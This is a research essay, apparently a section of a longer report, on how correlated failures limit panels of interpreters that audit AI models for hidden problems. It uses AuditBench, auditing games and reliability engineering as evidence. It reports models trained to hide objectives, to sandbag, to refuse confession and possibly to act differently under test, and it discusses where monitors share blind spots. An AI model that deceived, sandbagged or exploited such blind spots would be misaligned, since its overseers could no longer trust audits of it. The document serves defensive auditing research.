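With r at 70% and t at 80%, a single interpreter finds 56% of problems. Two tools with one reader find 67%, one tool with two readers finds 73%, and two fully separate interpreters find 81%. It is therefore better to vary whichever fails more often, the tool or the reader. The model overestimates the gain from either choice, because different tools often struggle with the same targets and different language models often make the same mistakes.

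On AuditBench, the agent reading the results was the weak point in some cases, and the tool was in others. The agent could not use what the autoencoder found about programming contests. The praise for Anthropic's researchers left no trace in the tool's results, so no reader could have found it there. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between tools and agents may narrow as agents improve. If so, changing the tool will become relatively more valuable.

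A panel of separate runs with different tools is better than one agent with all the tools, because a new tool can lead an agent to do less of what it would otherwise have done. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as whether the target wanted to preserve itself, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports a similar effect in Petri's own auditing model, which sometimes brought out less of the target's behaviour when given a codebase and got no convincing benefit from transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour.

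### What separated success from failure in two auditing games

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a game in which four teams investigated a model that secretly tried to do whatever reward models rate highly. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using autoencoders, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

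The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from the game which kind of access made the difference. The data offered a short route to the answer, because it included the documents from which the model had learned about the flaws in reward models. The other three teams could all read those documents, so their results are not three independent confirmations that white-box methods work. With only one target and four teams, luck could also have played a part.

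The adapter from *Introspection Adapters* has since been tried on a copy of this model based on Llama 3.3 70B. Across 100 general questions, the copy reported 16 of its 52 biases with the adapter and two without it. It never mentioned the aim behind them. Whether this counts as a success depends on the question put to the interpreter. Two interpreters could each report several odd habits without finding their common source.

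In another game, described by Shenoy and colleagues, a team at the UK AI Security Institute trained models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, and a second team tried to identify them. The second team used ten detection methods, including prompting, probes and further training intended to bring out hidden abilities. None reliably identified the sandbagging models.

If ten methods each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a target, all ten would fail together only about once in a thousand attempts. But if each had only a 5% chance, all ten would fail together about 60% of the time, even with no correlation between them. The game therefore doesn't show whether the methods shared a blind spot or were all too weak for the task. Either way, a developer who relied on the ten clean reports would miss the target.

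A new method later picked up a signal. With the adapter attached, the two sandbagging models described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their replies, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench targets that do not sandbag. The method did not identify what specifically the models were hiding, and 15.8% is a high rate for models that do not sandbag. Still, the result is some evidence that a different kind of method can add information where several existing ones have failed.

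### Autoencoders that differ only in their starting point

Researchers can also repeat one method on the same data, changing only its random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this on three language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, those with different starting values shared only 30% of their features. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent than the type researchers now favour. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features an autoencoder learns are a useful way to divide up activations, but not a complete list of the features the model really uses.

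Two interpreters with such dictionaries would see largely different evidence, but they may not be independent, because different features can carry the same information. Suppose that what matters in the activations varies in two dimensions, like a position on a map. One dictionary might have features for north and east, and another might have features for north-east and south-east. No feature in one matches a feature in the other, but either pair is enough to locate any point, so the second dictionary would add nothing to the first.

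Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that much of the disagreement between separately trained autoencoders comes from dividing the same structure into different features. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a similar one would reappear in another autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the model's output. The unstable ones mattered little individually and responded mostly to rare surface patterns in the text, but as a group they reflected structure that the autoencoders found every time. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise warns that two autoencoders with similar performance may not have the same features.

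Extra autoencoders could still help find a rare feature, which a seldom-used hidden behaviour might depend on. If a feature has a 30% chance of appearing in any one autoencoder, at least one of five will include it 83% of the time. But five autoencoders give the reader five times as many features to sort through, and AuditBench's agent already struggled with one autoencoder. The true chance may also be far below 30%, since Korznikov and colleagues found that three of four autoencoder designs recovered hardly any of the rarer features in their artificial data.

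### Disagreement without accuracy

Interpreters can disagree often and still make a bad panel. Two interpreters that each flag targets by tossing a coin will disagree on about half of them. If a flag from either one counts, the pair misses only 25% of the targets that have a problem, while each alone misses 50%. But the pair also flags 75% of the sound targets, so a flag is equally likely whether or not there is a problem. Complementary interpreters have to be right on different targets, which can only be tested on a mixture of sound and unsound models. AuditBench has no sound models, so a tool that raised more false alarms could look like a valuable addition to a panel.

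Disagreement between models can still be an easy way to choose which cases to examine more closely. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) used language models to judge the actions of other AI agents, such as writing code or calling a tool. The gap between the scores of two models from different families, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, helped separate good actions from bad ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the gap scored between 0.70 and 0.80, depending on the data set, while a measure of how much repeated answers varied in meaning scored between 0.68 and 0.71.

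### Changing the method or changing the developer

A rough calculation suggests that changing the method adds more independence than changing the model. AuditBench's best tool misses 42% of targets. If two interpreters each had that miss rate, and their errors were as correlated as Kim and colleagues' question-answering data suggest, the share of targets that both miss would be 28.4% with models from the same developer and 27.4% with models from different developers. In the earlier AuditBench example, replacing one of two chat-only runs with a run that had Petri's summaries cut the share that both missed from 27.2% to 14.5%.

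This comparison overstates the benefit of changing the method, because the first calculation averages over thousands of questions and the second uses two behaviours on which the tools have opposite strengths. Changing the developer is also a smaller step than changing the model, because two models from one company already differ. The studies of programs and numerical estimates found that a different model adds more than another attempt by the same one.

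In one experiment on a related task, adding models helped more than adding a second source of evidence. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* reports that the best single model found 13 known issues and all five models together found 20. When every model also received a summary of what AI agents had done when they took the tests, the five together found 21. One model improved from 11 issues to 16, but two others did worse. The four extra models therefore added seven issues and the summary added one, but the comparison is uneven because it sets four models against one input. Fuller records of the agents' work were more useful on another set of tests.

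The effect of a tool can also depend on which agent uses it. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave new statistical tools to four data-analysis agents running on models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The tools improved the agents' scores by 8% to 73%. In a separate experiment, agents designed such tools, and repeated runs of one agent with the same settings varied about as much as runs by different agents. The study used ordinary tables of data and did not measure joint failures. But if interpreters vary as much from run to run, chance could easily look like a difference between developers or methods when each interpreter is run only once.

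The evidence moderately favours varying the method over varying only the developer, as long as the new method is accurate and brings different evidence. Adding a second tool that reads the same activations on the same prompts, or another copy of an autoencoder, is likely to help much less. On the hardest targets, neither has a record of success. A sensible panel would therefore vary both, with a different language model reading each kind of evidence. Separating the two effects would require running several models with several methods on the same targets, and no published experiment has done this.

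## How much should agreement among interpreters raise confidence?

Miss rates describe how a panel performs on targets that have a problem. Someone reading the panel's reports needs to know how likely a target is to have a problem when every interpreter found nothing. Calculating this with Bayes' rule requires the probability that all the interpreters miss a problem together.

### What clean reports leave behind

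Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden problem before anyone examines it. Each interpreter misses 10% of problems and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models, and the false alarms are independent. Of 10,000 such models, 1,000 have a problem. One interpreter passes 100 of these and 8,550 of the 9,000 sound models. A model it passes therefore has a 100 in 8,650 chance of a problem, or about 1.2%.

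We can also write this with a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Sound models get a clean report 95% of the time and unsound ones 10%, so a clean report has a likelihood ratio of 9.5 in favour of soundness. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds before the evidence by this ratio to get the odds after it, so the odds that the target is sound rise from 9:1 to 85.5:1.

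If the interpreters miss problems independently, each clean report multiplies the odds that there is no problem by 9.5. Three reports multiply them by 857 and leave a 0.013% chance of a problem. If the interpreters are copies, the second and third reports only repeat the first and leave the odds unchanged. The table compares these extremes with two cases in between. In the earlier example of easy and hard targets, 1.8% of problems get past all three interpreters. In a panel with a blind spot, every interpreter misses the same 2% of problems, and the rest of each interpreter's 10% miss rate is independent.

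| How the misses are related | One clean report | Three clean reports | Five clean reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.2% | 0.013% | 0.00014% |
| Easy and hard targets | 1.2% | 0.24% | 0.053% |
| Blind spot in 2% of problems | 1.2% | 0.27% | 0.29% |
| Copies | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Every interpreter in the table has the same miss rate, yet the chance of a problem after three clean reports varies by a factor of about 90. Butler and Finelli give a more extreme example from software. Three programs each fail once in a million runs and run once a second. If they fail independently, a majority vote has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in any hour. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

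A blind spot limits what any number of interpreters can show. All of them pass at least 2% of unsound targets, and they cannot pass more than 100% of sound ones, so the likelihood ratio can never exceed

1 / 0.02 = 50.

If the chance of a problem starts at 10%, this leaves at least a 0.22% chance, and if it starts at 50%, at least 2%. To justify the 0.013% in the table, a developer would need to know that the panel's blind spot covers fewer than one problem in 857.

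In the table, five clean reports from the panel with a blind spot are slightly weaker evidence that the target is sound than three. Interpreters occasionally raise false alarms about sound targets, so all twenty find no problem in a sound target only 36% of the time, but they never find one in a target in the blind spot. Twenty clean reports therefore leave a 0.6% chance of a problem, more than twice the chance after three. This assumes that interpreters never raise an alarm of any kind about a target in the blind spot. If they raise mistaken alarms about such targets as often as about sound ones, extra clean reports do not weaken the evidence, and the likelihood ratio approaches 50.

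These examples also assume better interpreters than anyone has demonstrated on planted behaviours. AuditBench's best tool missed 42% of those behaviours. With that miss rate and the same assumed false-alarm rate, one clean report lowers the chance of a problem only from 10% to 4.7%.

### Averages and votes

For numerical estimates, the formula given earlier, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives the effective number of independent estimates in a panel of n whose errors have a correlation of ρ. If each estimate's error has variance σ², the error of the panel's average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The error of the average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m, and setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula.

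Spiro found an average correlation (ρ) of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models. At that correlation, three estimates are worth 1.18 independent ones, five are worth 1.23 and thirty are worth 1.29. Adding more estimates can never raise this above 1/0.77, or about 1.30.

The value of agreement among interpreters depends on how often all of them are wrong at once, which the correlation between pairs does not determine. The formula for the effective number of interpreters describes how errors of different sizes cancel in an average, but clean reports have no sizes to cancel, so a low effective number does not mean that five interpreters are worth little more than one. In the example of easy and hard targets, the misses of any two interpreters have a correlation of 0.34. A panel with a blind spot covering 3.6% of problems, whose members each miss 10% overall, has the same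 correlation. On the easy and hard targets, three interpreters all miss 1.8% of problems and five all miss 0.37%. With the blind spot, three all miss 3.7% and five still miss 3.6%. Both panels of five have the same effective number, although the one with the blind spot misses about ten times as many problems.

The formula also implies that extra estimates never make an average worse, whereas a majority vote can get worse as the panel grows, as the earlier examples showed.

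### Two arguments for one claim

Engineers who have to convince a regulator that a system is safe face a similar problem, and some combine separate arguments, called legs. The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power plant in Britain used two legs to support a claim about its protection software. One leg used indirect evidence, such as the quality of the design process, and the other used direct evaluation of the finished system. Other safety cases use different legs, such as a mathematical proof and statistical testing.

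Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, analysed how much a second leg adds. Each leg consists of evidence and of assumptions that make the evidence relevant. For example, 4,603 test runs without a failure justify 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided that the tests resemble real use. Write α for the doubt that remains if the assumptions hold, and p for the probability that they don't. If we suppose, to be cautious, that the claim is false whenever the assumptions are, the total doubt is at most

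p + (1 − p)α.

If α and p are both 10%, the doubt is 19%, so the leg gives 81% confidence. More tests reduce α, but the doubt can't fall below p.

A clean report from a behavioural interpreter relies on the assumption that the target behaves in tests as it does in use. If the target recognises tests and behaves differently in them, a thousand more conversations of the same kind won't show that the assumption is false. An interpreter that reads activations relies on a different assumption, perhaps that the behaviour leaves a trace in the activations for the prompts it uses.

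If a second leg of the same quality is added, Bloomfield and Littlewood replace p in the formula with r, the probability that the assumptions of both legs are false. This cautiously treats two sound legs as no better than one. If the assumptions are only ever false together, r is also 10% and confidence stays at 81%. Confidence rises to 85.5% if r is 5%. If the assumptions fail independently, r is 1% and confidence is 89.1%, almost the 90% that one leg gives when its assumptions are certain. On the optimistic view that two sound legs establish the claim beyond doubt, independence would give 97.2%.

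Applying this to interpreters requires an estimate of r. An engineer can list each interpreter's assumptions and judge how likely each is to fail, but estimating the probability that they fail on the same target takes data or a good understanding of the methods. Bloomfield and Littlewood did not expect the assumptions to fail independently, because finding one false suggests that people don't understand the system well in general. They also cited a study of physical constants such as the speed of light, which found that physicists overestimated the accuracy of their measurements for more than a century, even though laboratories around the world checked one another's work.

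### When a second argument lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, worked through a more detailed example. The claim is again that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One leg of the argument is a set of tests that showed no failures, as judged by an oracle that may be faulty. The other is a formal verification that the program meets its specification, which may be wrong. Littlewood and Wright assume that a faulty oracle never reports a failure and that every program passes verification if the specification is wrong. An assessor starts with beliefs about the oracle and the specification and updates them as the evidence comes in.

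In the paper's most encouraging example, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 and the two together leave 0.045. This result depends on favourable beliefs. The assessor gives the specification a 35% chance of being wrong and the oracle a 50% chance, but gives only a 10% chance to both being wrong. That chance would be 17.5% if the errors were independent, so the assessor believes that an error in one makes an error in the other less likely, although the paper gives the covariance as positive. Repeating the calculation with independent errors gives a combined doubt of about 0.07. With a 25% chance that both are wrong, the doubt is about 0.09, so the second leg removes only about a quarter of the doubt left by the first.

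A second leg can reduce confidence. In another of their examples, the assessor starts 80.0% confident in the claim. A successful verification alone raises this to 96.6%, and 10,006 failure-free tests alone raise it to 99.96%. Both together raise it to only 96.7%, so an assessor who has seen the tests becomes less confident on learning that the program also passed verification.

The reason is that the assessor expected the program to fail verification. The assessor is almost certain that the specification is correct, but a program almost never passes verification against a correct specification unless it is free of faults, and the assessor thinks such programs are rare. The chance of passing is about 0.85% if the specification is correct and 100% if it is wrong, so a pass raises the chance of a wrong specification from about 0.04% to 3.7%. The assessor also believes that anyone who got the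 specification wrong probably got the oracle wrong too, in which case the failure-free tests are worthless.

Littlewood and Wright doubt that some of the beliefs in this example are realistic and leave open whether real experts would ever hold similar ones. They searched for a case in which adding tests to a successful verification lowers confidence and didn't find one. But the mechanism could easily affect interpreters. If an interpreter nearly always reports some minor oddity, even in sound models, but reports nothing about one target, it may be more likely that the tool is reading the wrong part of the network than that the model is exceptionally clean. To rule this out, a developer needs to know how often the interpreter returns a clean report on sound models when it is working and how often it does so when it is broken.

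### Varied evidence against repeated evidence

A second interpreter may not always provide stronger evidence than a second run of the first. The variety-of-evidence thesis in the philosophy of science holds that, other things being equal, evidence from independent sources confirms a hypothesis more than repeating the same test does. But Hartmann and Bovens (2001) showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that a hypothesis can receive more confirmation from one instrument than from several independent ones.

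A simplified version with interpreters shows how this works. Suppose an interpreter has a 20% chance of being reliable, in which case it is always right. Otherwise it is useless and flags targets at random 10% of the time. Write x for the odds that it is reliable (0.25) and a for the random flag rate (0.1). Two flags on the same target have a likelihood ratio in favour of a problem of

- 1 + x/a² = 26 if they come from two runs of one interpreter,
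- (1 + x/a)² = 12.25 if they come from two separate interpreters.

Two flags from the same interpreter are better evidence than one flag from each of two interpreters whenever 2a + x is less than 1. A useless interpreter would rarely flag the same target twice, so the second flag is good evidence that the interpreter works. With two interpreters, both could be useless and each could have flagged the target once by chance.

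The result reverses for clean reports. A useless interpreter that flags 10% of targets passes the other 90%, so passing a target twice is no sign that the interpreter works. The likelihood ratio for soundness is 1.3 for two clean reports from one interpreter and 1.6 for one clean report from each of two, so both are weak evidence, but using two interpreters is better.

The example also assumes that useless interpreters err at random. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticised Bovens and Hartmann for making this assumption. In his model, an unreliable source has a systematic bias. If a useless interpreter gives the same verdict every time, a second run adds nothing, so two flags from one interpreter are worth only 3.5, compared with 12.25 for one flag from each of two interpreters. This restores the variety-of-evidence thesis when full dependence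 is compared with full independence.

It can fail again when sources are partly independent. Suppose two interpreters are always either both reliable or both useless, perhaps because they run on the same model, but when useless, each has a fixed verdict that is independent of the other's. Two flags are then worth 26 again, more than two flags from fully independent interpreters, because agreement is now evidence that both are reliable. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that in both earlier models an unreliable instrument provides no information. It proposes a model in which reliable instruments sometimes err at random and biased ones do not always err the same way. This is closer to AI interpreters, which can succeed in some runs on a target and fail in others.

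To choose between another run and another interpreter, we would therefore need to know whether an interpreter's errors on a given target vary from run to run. The evidence is mixed. On AuditBench, runs of one agent on the same target could end differently, so repeated runs can find what a single run misses. But in the study of Fermi questions, one model's repeated estimates shared much more of their error than estimates from different models did, which is closer to Claveau's picture. After a clean report, a different interpreter is usually the better choice, whether or not errors vary between runs. After a suspicious finding, running the same interpreter again is a reasonable first step.

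### Pairing a complex interpreter with a simple one

Sizewell B also shows another way to get more from two systems, which is to make one so simple that it may have no design faults. Its main protection system contains about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. The backup is made of hard-wired electronics and does much less, but either system can shut the reactor down.

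Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed why this helps. Let pA be the probability that the complex system fails on a given demand, and pB the probability that the simple one is imperfect, meaning that it fails on at least one possible demand. If the simple system is perfect, the pair never fails. If it isn't, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever the complex one does. The probability that the pair fails is then at most

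pA × pB.

Multiplying two failure rates in this way is normally a mistake, because some inputs are hard for both systems. Here, though, the second number is the probability that the simple system is imperfect. Perfection is a property of the simple system as a whole, so it doesn't depend on how hard a particular input is.

The people assessing the pair can still have linked doubts about pA and pB, for example because both systems might rest on the same misunderstanding of what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for faults common to both:

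C + (1 − C) × pA × pB.

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for pA and 1 in 100 for pB, which gives a total of about 2 in 100,000. If both systems were much better, with pA and pB at 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because C would not have changed. A shared blind spot limits a panel of interpreters in the same way.

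An interpreter could take the place of the complex system. Suppose it misses 10% of problems, a simple check has a 20% chance of being imperfect, and 2% of problems defeat both for a common reason. Together they then miss at most 4% of problems. But a single miss within its scope would show that the check is imperfect, and every tool on AuditBench missed some planted behaviours, so none of them could serve as the check. Nobody can formally prove that a tool detects every hidden goal either, because hidden goals have no formal definition.

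A narrow check is more plausible, such as a program that searches the training data for an exact trigger phrase or one that records every attempt by the target to open a network connection. Such simple checks cannot detect other kinds of problems. To use the formula, a developer would need good reasons to believe that the check is perfect within its scope, as well as an estimate of C. Testing can measure the complex interpreter's miss rate, but it cannot establish that the narrow check is perfect.

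### Why a disagreement can be worth more than an agreement

In the example with a 10% chance of a problem, when one of three interpreters flags the target, the chance falls to 2.2% if their misses are independent and to 5.2% with easy and hard targets. Three clean reports would lower it to 0.013% or 0.24%, respectively. A problem is therefore many times more likely after a lone flag than after three clean reports, but a majority vote would pass the target in both cases and discard that information. With only two interpreters, one flag and one clean report raise the chance from 10% to 17% if misses are independent and to 12% with easy and hard targets.

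How the misses are related also matters less after a disagreement than after an agreement. When all three interpreters report no problem, the chance that there is one differs by a factor of 18 between the case with independent misses and the case with easy and hard targets. When one of the three flags a problem, the chance differs by a factor of only 2.4. A developer who doesn't know how much the interpreters' failures overlap can therefore interpret a disagreement more confidently than an agreement.

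Even without an answer key, disagreements also give a minimum number of errors. If two interpreters disagree about whether 60 of 1,000 targets have a problem, at least 60 of their reports are wrong. Their agreement on the other 940 gives no such minimum, since they could be right about all of them or wrong together about many. An interpreter that reports a problem can also provide evidence to check, such as a conversation in which the target misbehaved. Bloomfield and Littlewood note that one failure in testing refutes a proof that failures are impossible. Similarly, one reproducible example of a hidden behaviour outweighs any number of clean reports.

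Engineers sometimes build systems to act on any disagreement. Bishop calculated that if each program has a 75% chance of being free of faults, a majority vote of three is certain to hide any faults in 84% of cases, while a pair that shuts down whenever its members disagree is safe in 94%. Ignoring a dissenting system can be dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two of its engines stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, but the one in charge had a fault that kept its commands from reaching them. A separate component monitored the fuel level and could generate a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that component unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms.

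### Shared false alarms

When interpreters agree that a target does have a problem, the main concern is false alarms. With the same figures as before, 1,000 of 10,000 targets have a problem, and two interpreters with independent errors both flag 810 of them. They also both flag about 23 of the 9,000 targets without a problem, so a target with two flags has a 97% chance of having a problem.

Now suppose that 2% of sound models have some harmless feature that every interpreter mistakes for a problem, while each interpreter's false alarm rate stays at 5%. Both interpreters then flag about 188 sound models, and the chance that a model flagged by both is unsound falls to 81%. Adding interpreters would not help, because they would all flag the 180 sound models with this feature. Sound models outnumber unsound ones nine to one in this example, so a small shared weakness produces many false alarms.

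Steering towards honesty produced false confessions on AuditBench. Two interpreters that steer a target in the same way could get the same false confession and both report it, even if they run on different language models.

Shared false alarms matter much less for clean reports. If three interpreters raised all their false alarms on the same 5% of sound models, all three would pass 95% of sound models instead of 86%, so a clean report from all three would be slightly stronger evidence of soundness. A developer therefore needs to measure separately how often interpreters miss the same problems, to judge their clean reports, and how often they wrongly flag the same sound models, to judge their warnings. AuditBench can supply only the first measurement, because its targets include no sound models.

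## How can shared failures be measured and reduced?

Measuring how often interpreters miss the same problem requires suitable targets, and AuditBench supplies most of them. Pato Nogueira and colleagues have already worked out how to vary one factor at a time and compare the number of shared failures with the number expected if interpreters failed independently. A study would mainly need to add models without a problem to find and a way to handle interpreters that succeed in one run and fail in the next.

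### An experiment on joint misses

The experimenter first plants a behaviour in each target through training. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some targets on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown it. They then trained the targets not to confess, and checked that the behaviour had survived by putting each target through 50 scenarios designed to bring it out.

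The next step is to add clean controls, which should go through the same training as the targets, with harmless material in place of the behaviour. An unmodified base model would make a poor control because fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) can leave readable traces in a model's activations. An interpreter could then score well by detecting the fine-tuning, without finding out what was wrong with the model. The instructions must also let interpreters report nothing, because AuditBench's agent always had to name ten candidate behaviours, which would produce ten false alarms on every sound model.

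People should check the alarms that interpreters raise about controls, because an interpreter may have correctly reported an odd habit of the base model that nobody planted. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* describes a similar case, in which all five models noticed that a reference solution dropped two samples without the instructions mentioning it. The human experts had missed this, so the discovery did not count as a match when the researchers scored findings against the experts' corrections.

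The experimenter then needs six interpreters, made up of a baseline, four variants that each change one thing, and one that changes everything at once. The first variant uses another model from the same developer, the second uses a model from a different developer, the third uses a different method, and the fourth asks a different question. Changing the developer also changes the model, so the effect of the developer is the difference between the results for the first two variants. With 56 targets, 56 controls and 16 runs on each, the six interpreters need 10,752 runs, slightly fewer than the 11,648 in AuditBench.

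Each run on a target counts as a hit or a miss. Suppose interpreter A misses a target in 8 of 16 runs and B misses it in 4 of 16. If the runs have no contact with one another, the two both miss this target 12.5% of the time. Averaging this figure over all the targets gives their joint miss rate, which the experimenter can compare with the product of their overall miss rates, the figure for independent misses. When pairing an interpreter with itself, the experimenter should count only pairs of different runs. Eight misses in 16 runs then give

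(8 × 7) / (16 × 15) = 23.3%,

instead of 25%.

The same records can reveal contact between interpreters. If A and B miss a target together more often when they run at the same time than in different weeks, they may have exchanged information or relied on the same faulty service.

### How many targets are enough?

If two interpreters never miss the same target, their joint miss rate could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate r at which n targets would produce no joint misses only 5% of the time:

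(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05.

For large n, r is about 3/n.

| Targets, with no joint misses | Upper limit on the joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 56 | 5.2% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| about 300,000 | 0.001% |

AuditBench falls between the first two rows, because its 56 targets contain only 14 behaviours, each planted in four ways. If the behaviour alone determined how hard a target is, the four versions would count as one observation. More runs on the same targets would give no information about other behaviours. A single joint miss would raise the number of targets needed for a 1% limit from 299 to 473.

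A clean record is also weak evidence of independence. Two interpreters that each miss 10% of problems independently have a 57% chance of getting through 56 targets without a joint miss. In the earlier example of easy and hard targets, where they jointly miss 4.1%, the chance is still 10%. A clean record is therefore about six times as likely if the interpreters are independent, which is not much given how rarely researchers have found independent failures in programs and in question answering.

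When joint misses do occur, the experimenter can estimate the correlation between the two interpreters' misses. If each misses about half of T targets, the standard error of a correlation ρ is roughly

√((1 − ρ²) / T).

A correlation of 0.40 measured on 56 targets has a standard error of 0.12. That is precise enough to reject independence but not to detect a small effect of sharing a developer. In the Helm data, correlations were about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.40 for models from different developers, and detecting that difference would take several thousand targets.

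The experimenter should also count how often three or more interpreters miss the same target, because a shared blind spot and varying difficulty can look the same when interpreters are compared only in pairs. In the earlier examples, all three interpreters missed a problem 3.7% of the time in one and 1.8% in the other. That difference amounts to about one target in a test of 56, but 19 in a test of 1,000.

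### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

Butler and Finelli showed that the amount of testing needed grows quickly as the allowed failure rate falls. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. A test that rarely passes a bad system or rejects a good one needs about three failures, which would take those 10,000 copies 342 years.

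Fixing faults during testing does not shorten the testing enough. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six versions as the experimenters removed its faults. If this trend continued, they would have to remove about 17 faults to reach one failure in a billion hours. Finding the last of them would take about 22 billion test cases, or 42 years of testing at a thousand times normal speed.

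Using several programs does not avoid the problem. If a system fails whenever two of its three versions fail together, it fails at least as often as any pair does. For the system to have a one in a billion failure rate, every pair must therefore fail together no more often than that. Testers would have to measure each pair's rate directly unless they had a model of how the failures are related. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can check such a model only at failure rates high enough to observe.

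A long service record has the same limitation. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed at almost the same time as it landed in Taipei, which disabled the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew stopped the aircraft about 30 feet before the end of the runway. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) states that the software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles without another report of this problem.

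Interpreters can be tested on far fewer cases than programs can. Knight and Leveson could generate a million inputs automatically, whereas someone has to train each new target and think of a behaviour to plant in it. Nobody will train 300,000 targets to confirm that only one problem in 100,000 gets past all five interpreters. But developers can benefit from much weaker claims. If a model has a 10% chance of a hidden problem and a pair of interpreters has a joint miss rate of 1%, clean reports from both reduce that chance to about 0.1%. Confirming that miss rate would take about 300 targets, which is a large but feasible project.

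### Planted behaviours and real problems

A measured miss rate may not apply to problems that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their targets may be easier to audit than models in which a problem emerges more diffusely, because they trained each behaviour in deliberately. *How to train your model organism* gives some evidence that such details matter. A tool that reads activations detected less of a planted gender bias in targets that had kept more of the original model's general chat quality (correlation −0.40), and a real flaw might well occur in a model with its general quality intact. But among targets with a planted racial bias, the tool detected more in those that were more accurate in their clinical field (correlation 0.49), so no simple rule covers both cases.

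Planted behaviours could also be harder to find than real ones. AuditBench's target models often revealed their planted behaviours until the researchers trained them not to, and a model with an accidental flaw may not have had such training.

The way researchers plant behaviours can also make two methods look more complementary than they are. Suppose an interpreter that reads activations misses 20% of planted behaviours and one that uses conversation misses 40%, independently. Together they miss 8%. If every planted behaviour leaves a trace in the activations but 30% of real problems don't, the first interpreter misses 44% of real problems and the pair misses 17.6%, more than twice the measured rate.

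An experimenter can look for this by calculating joint misses separately for each method of planting behaviours. A stricter test would choose a panel using targets made by some training methods and measure it on targets made by another. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly recommend testing individual tools on many kinds of targets, because nobody knows which kind best resembles future models.

Even without an answer key, the overlap between two interpreters' findings gives a rough estimate of how many real problems both missed. Suppose A and B examine the same batch of models, and people confirm 30 problems that A found and 25 that B found, with 20 in common. A found 80% of B's problems. If it also found 80% of all problems, there are 37.5 in total, and the pair, which found 35, missed two or three. This calculation, which ecologists also use to estimate animal populations, assumes that the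 misses are independent. If the interpreters tend to miss the same problems, the true total will usually be higher than the estimate.

### What aircraft and nuclear engineers claim for diversity

The flight controls of the Airbus A320 use two types of computer, built by different manufacturers with different processors. Each type has one program that controls the aircraft and another that monitors it. If the two programs' outputs differ by too much for too long, the system disconnects that computer. Airbus developed all four programs to the strictest civil standard of the time and treated their differences as an extra precaution, not as a reason to reduce quality work. The variety helped with at least one hardware problem, when an air conditioning failure knocked out both computers of one type and the other type took over. The failed computers contained a part that did not meet its temperature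 specification.

On an earlier Boeing project that led to the 777's flight controls, separate teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence. Most of the variety in the 777's flight computers comes from their three different processors and the compilers those processors need. Ashmore and colleagues found no specific claim, in numbers or otherwise, about how well diversity worked on either aircraft. According to the main standard for airborne software, the degree of dissimilarity between programs usually cannot be measured.

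US nuclear engineers have a more systematic method. Preckshot's 1994 report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, lists six kinds of diversity and ranks the factors that increase each. The last column of this table adds possible equivalents for interpreters.

| Kind | Strongest factor | Weakest factor | Possible equivalent for interpreters |
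|---|---|---|---|
| Design | different technologies, such as analogue and digital | different arrangement of components | a language-model agent and a simple fixed check |
| Equipment | different makers and fundamentally different designs | different versions of one design | language models from different families |
| Functional | different physical mechanisms | different response times | looking for hidden goals and looking for triggers |
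| Human | different companies | different testers or installers | separate developers |
| Signal | different quantities, sensed by different physical effects | the same quantity, sensed by another set of similar sensors | conversations and training data |
| Software | different algorithms and logic | different programming languages | different strategies of investigation |

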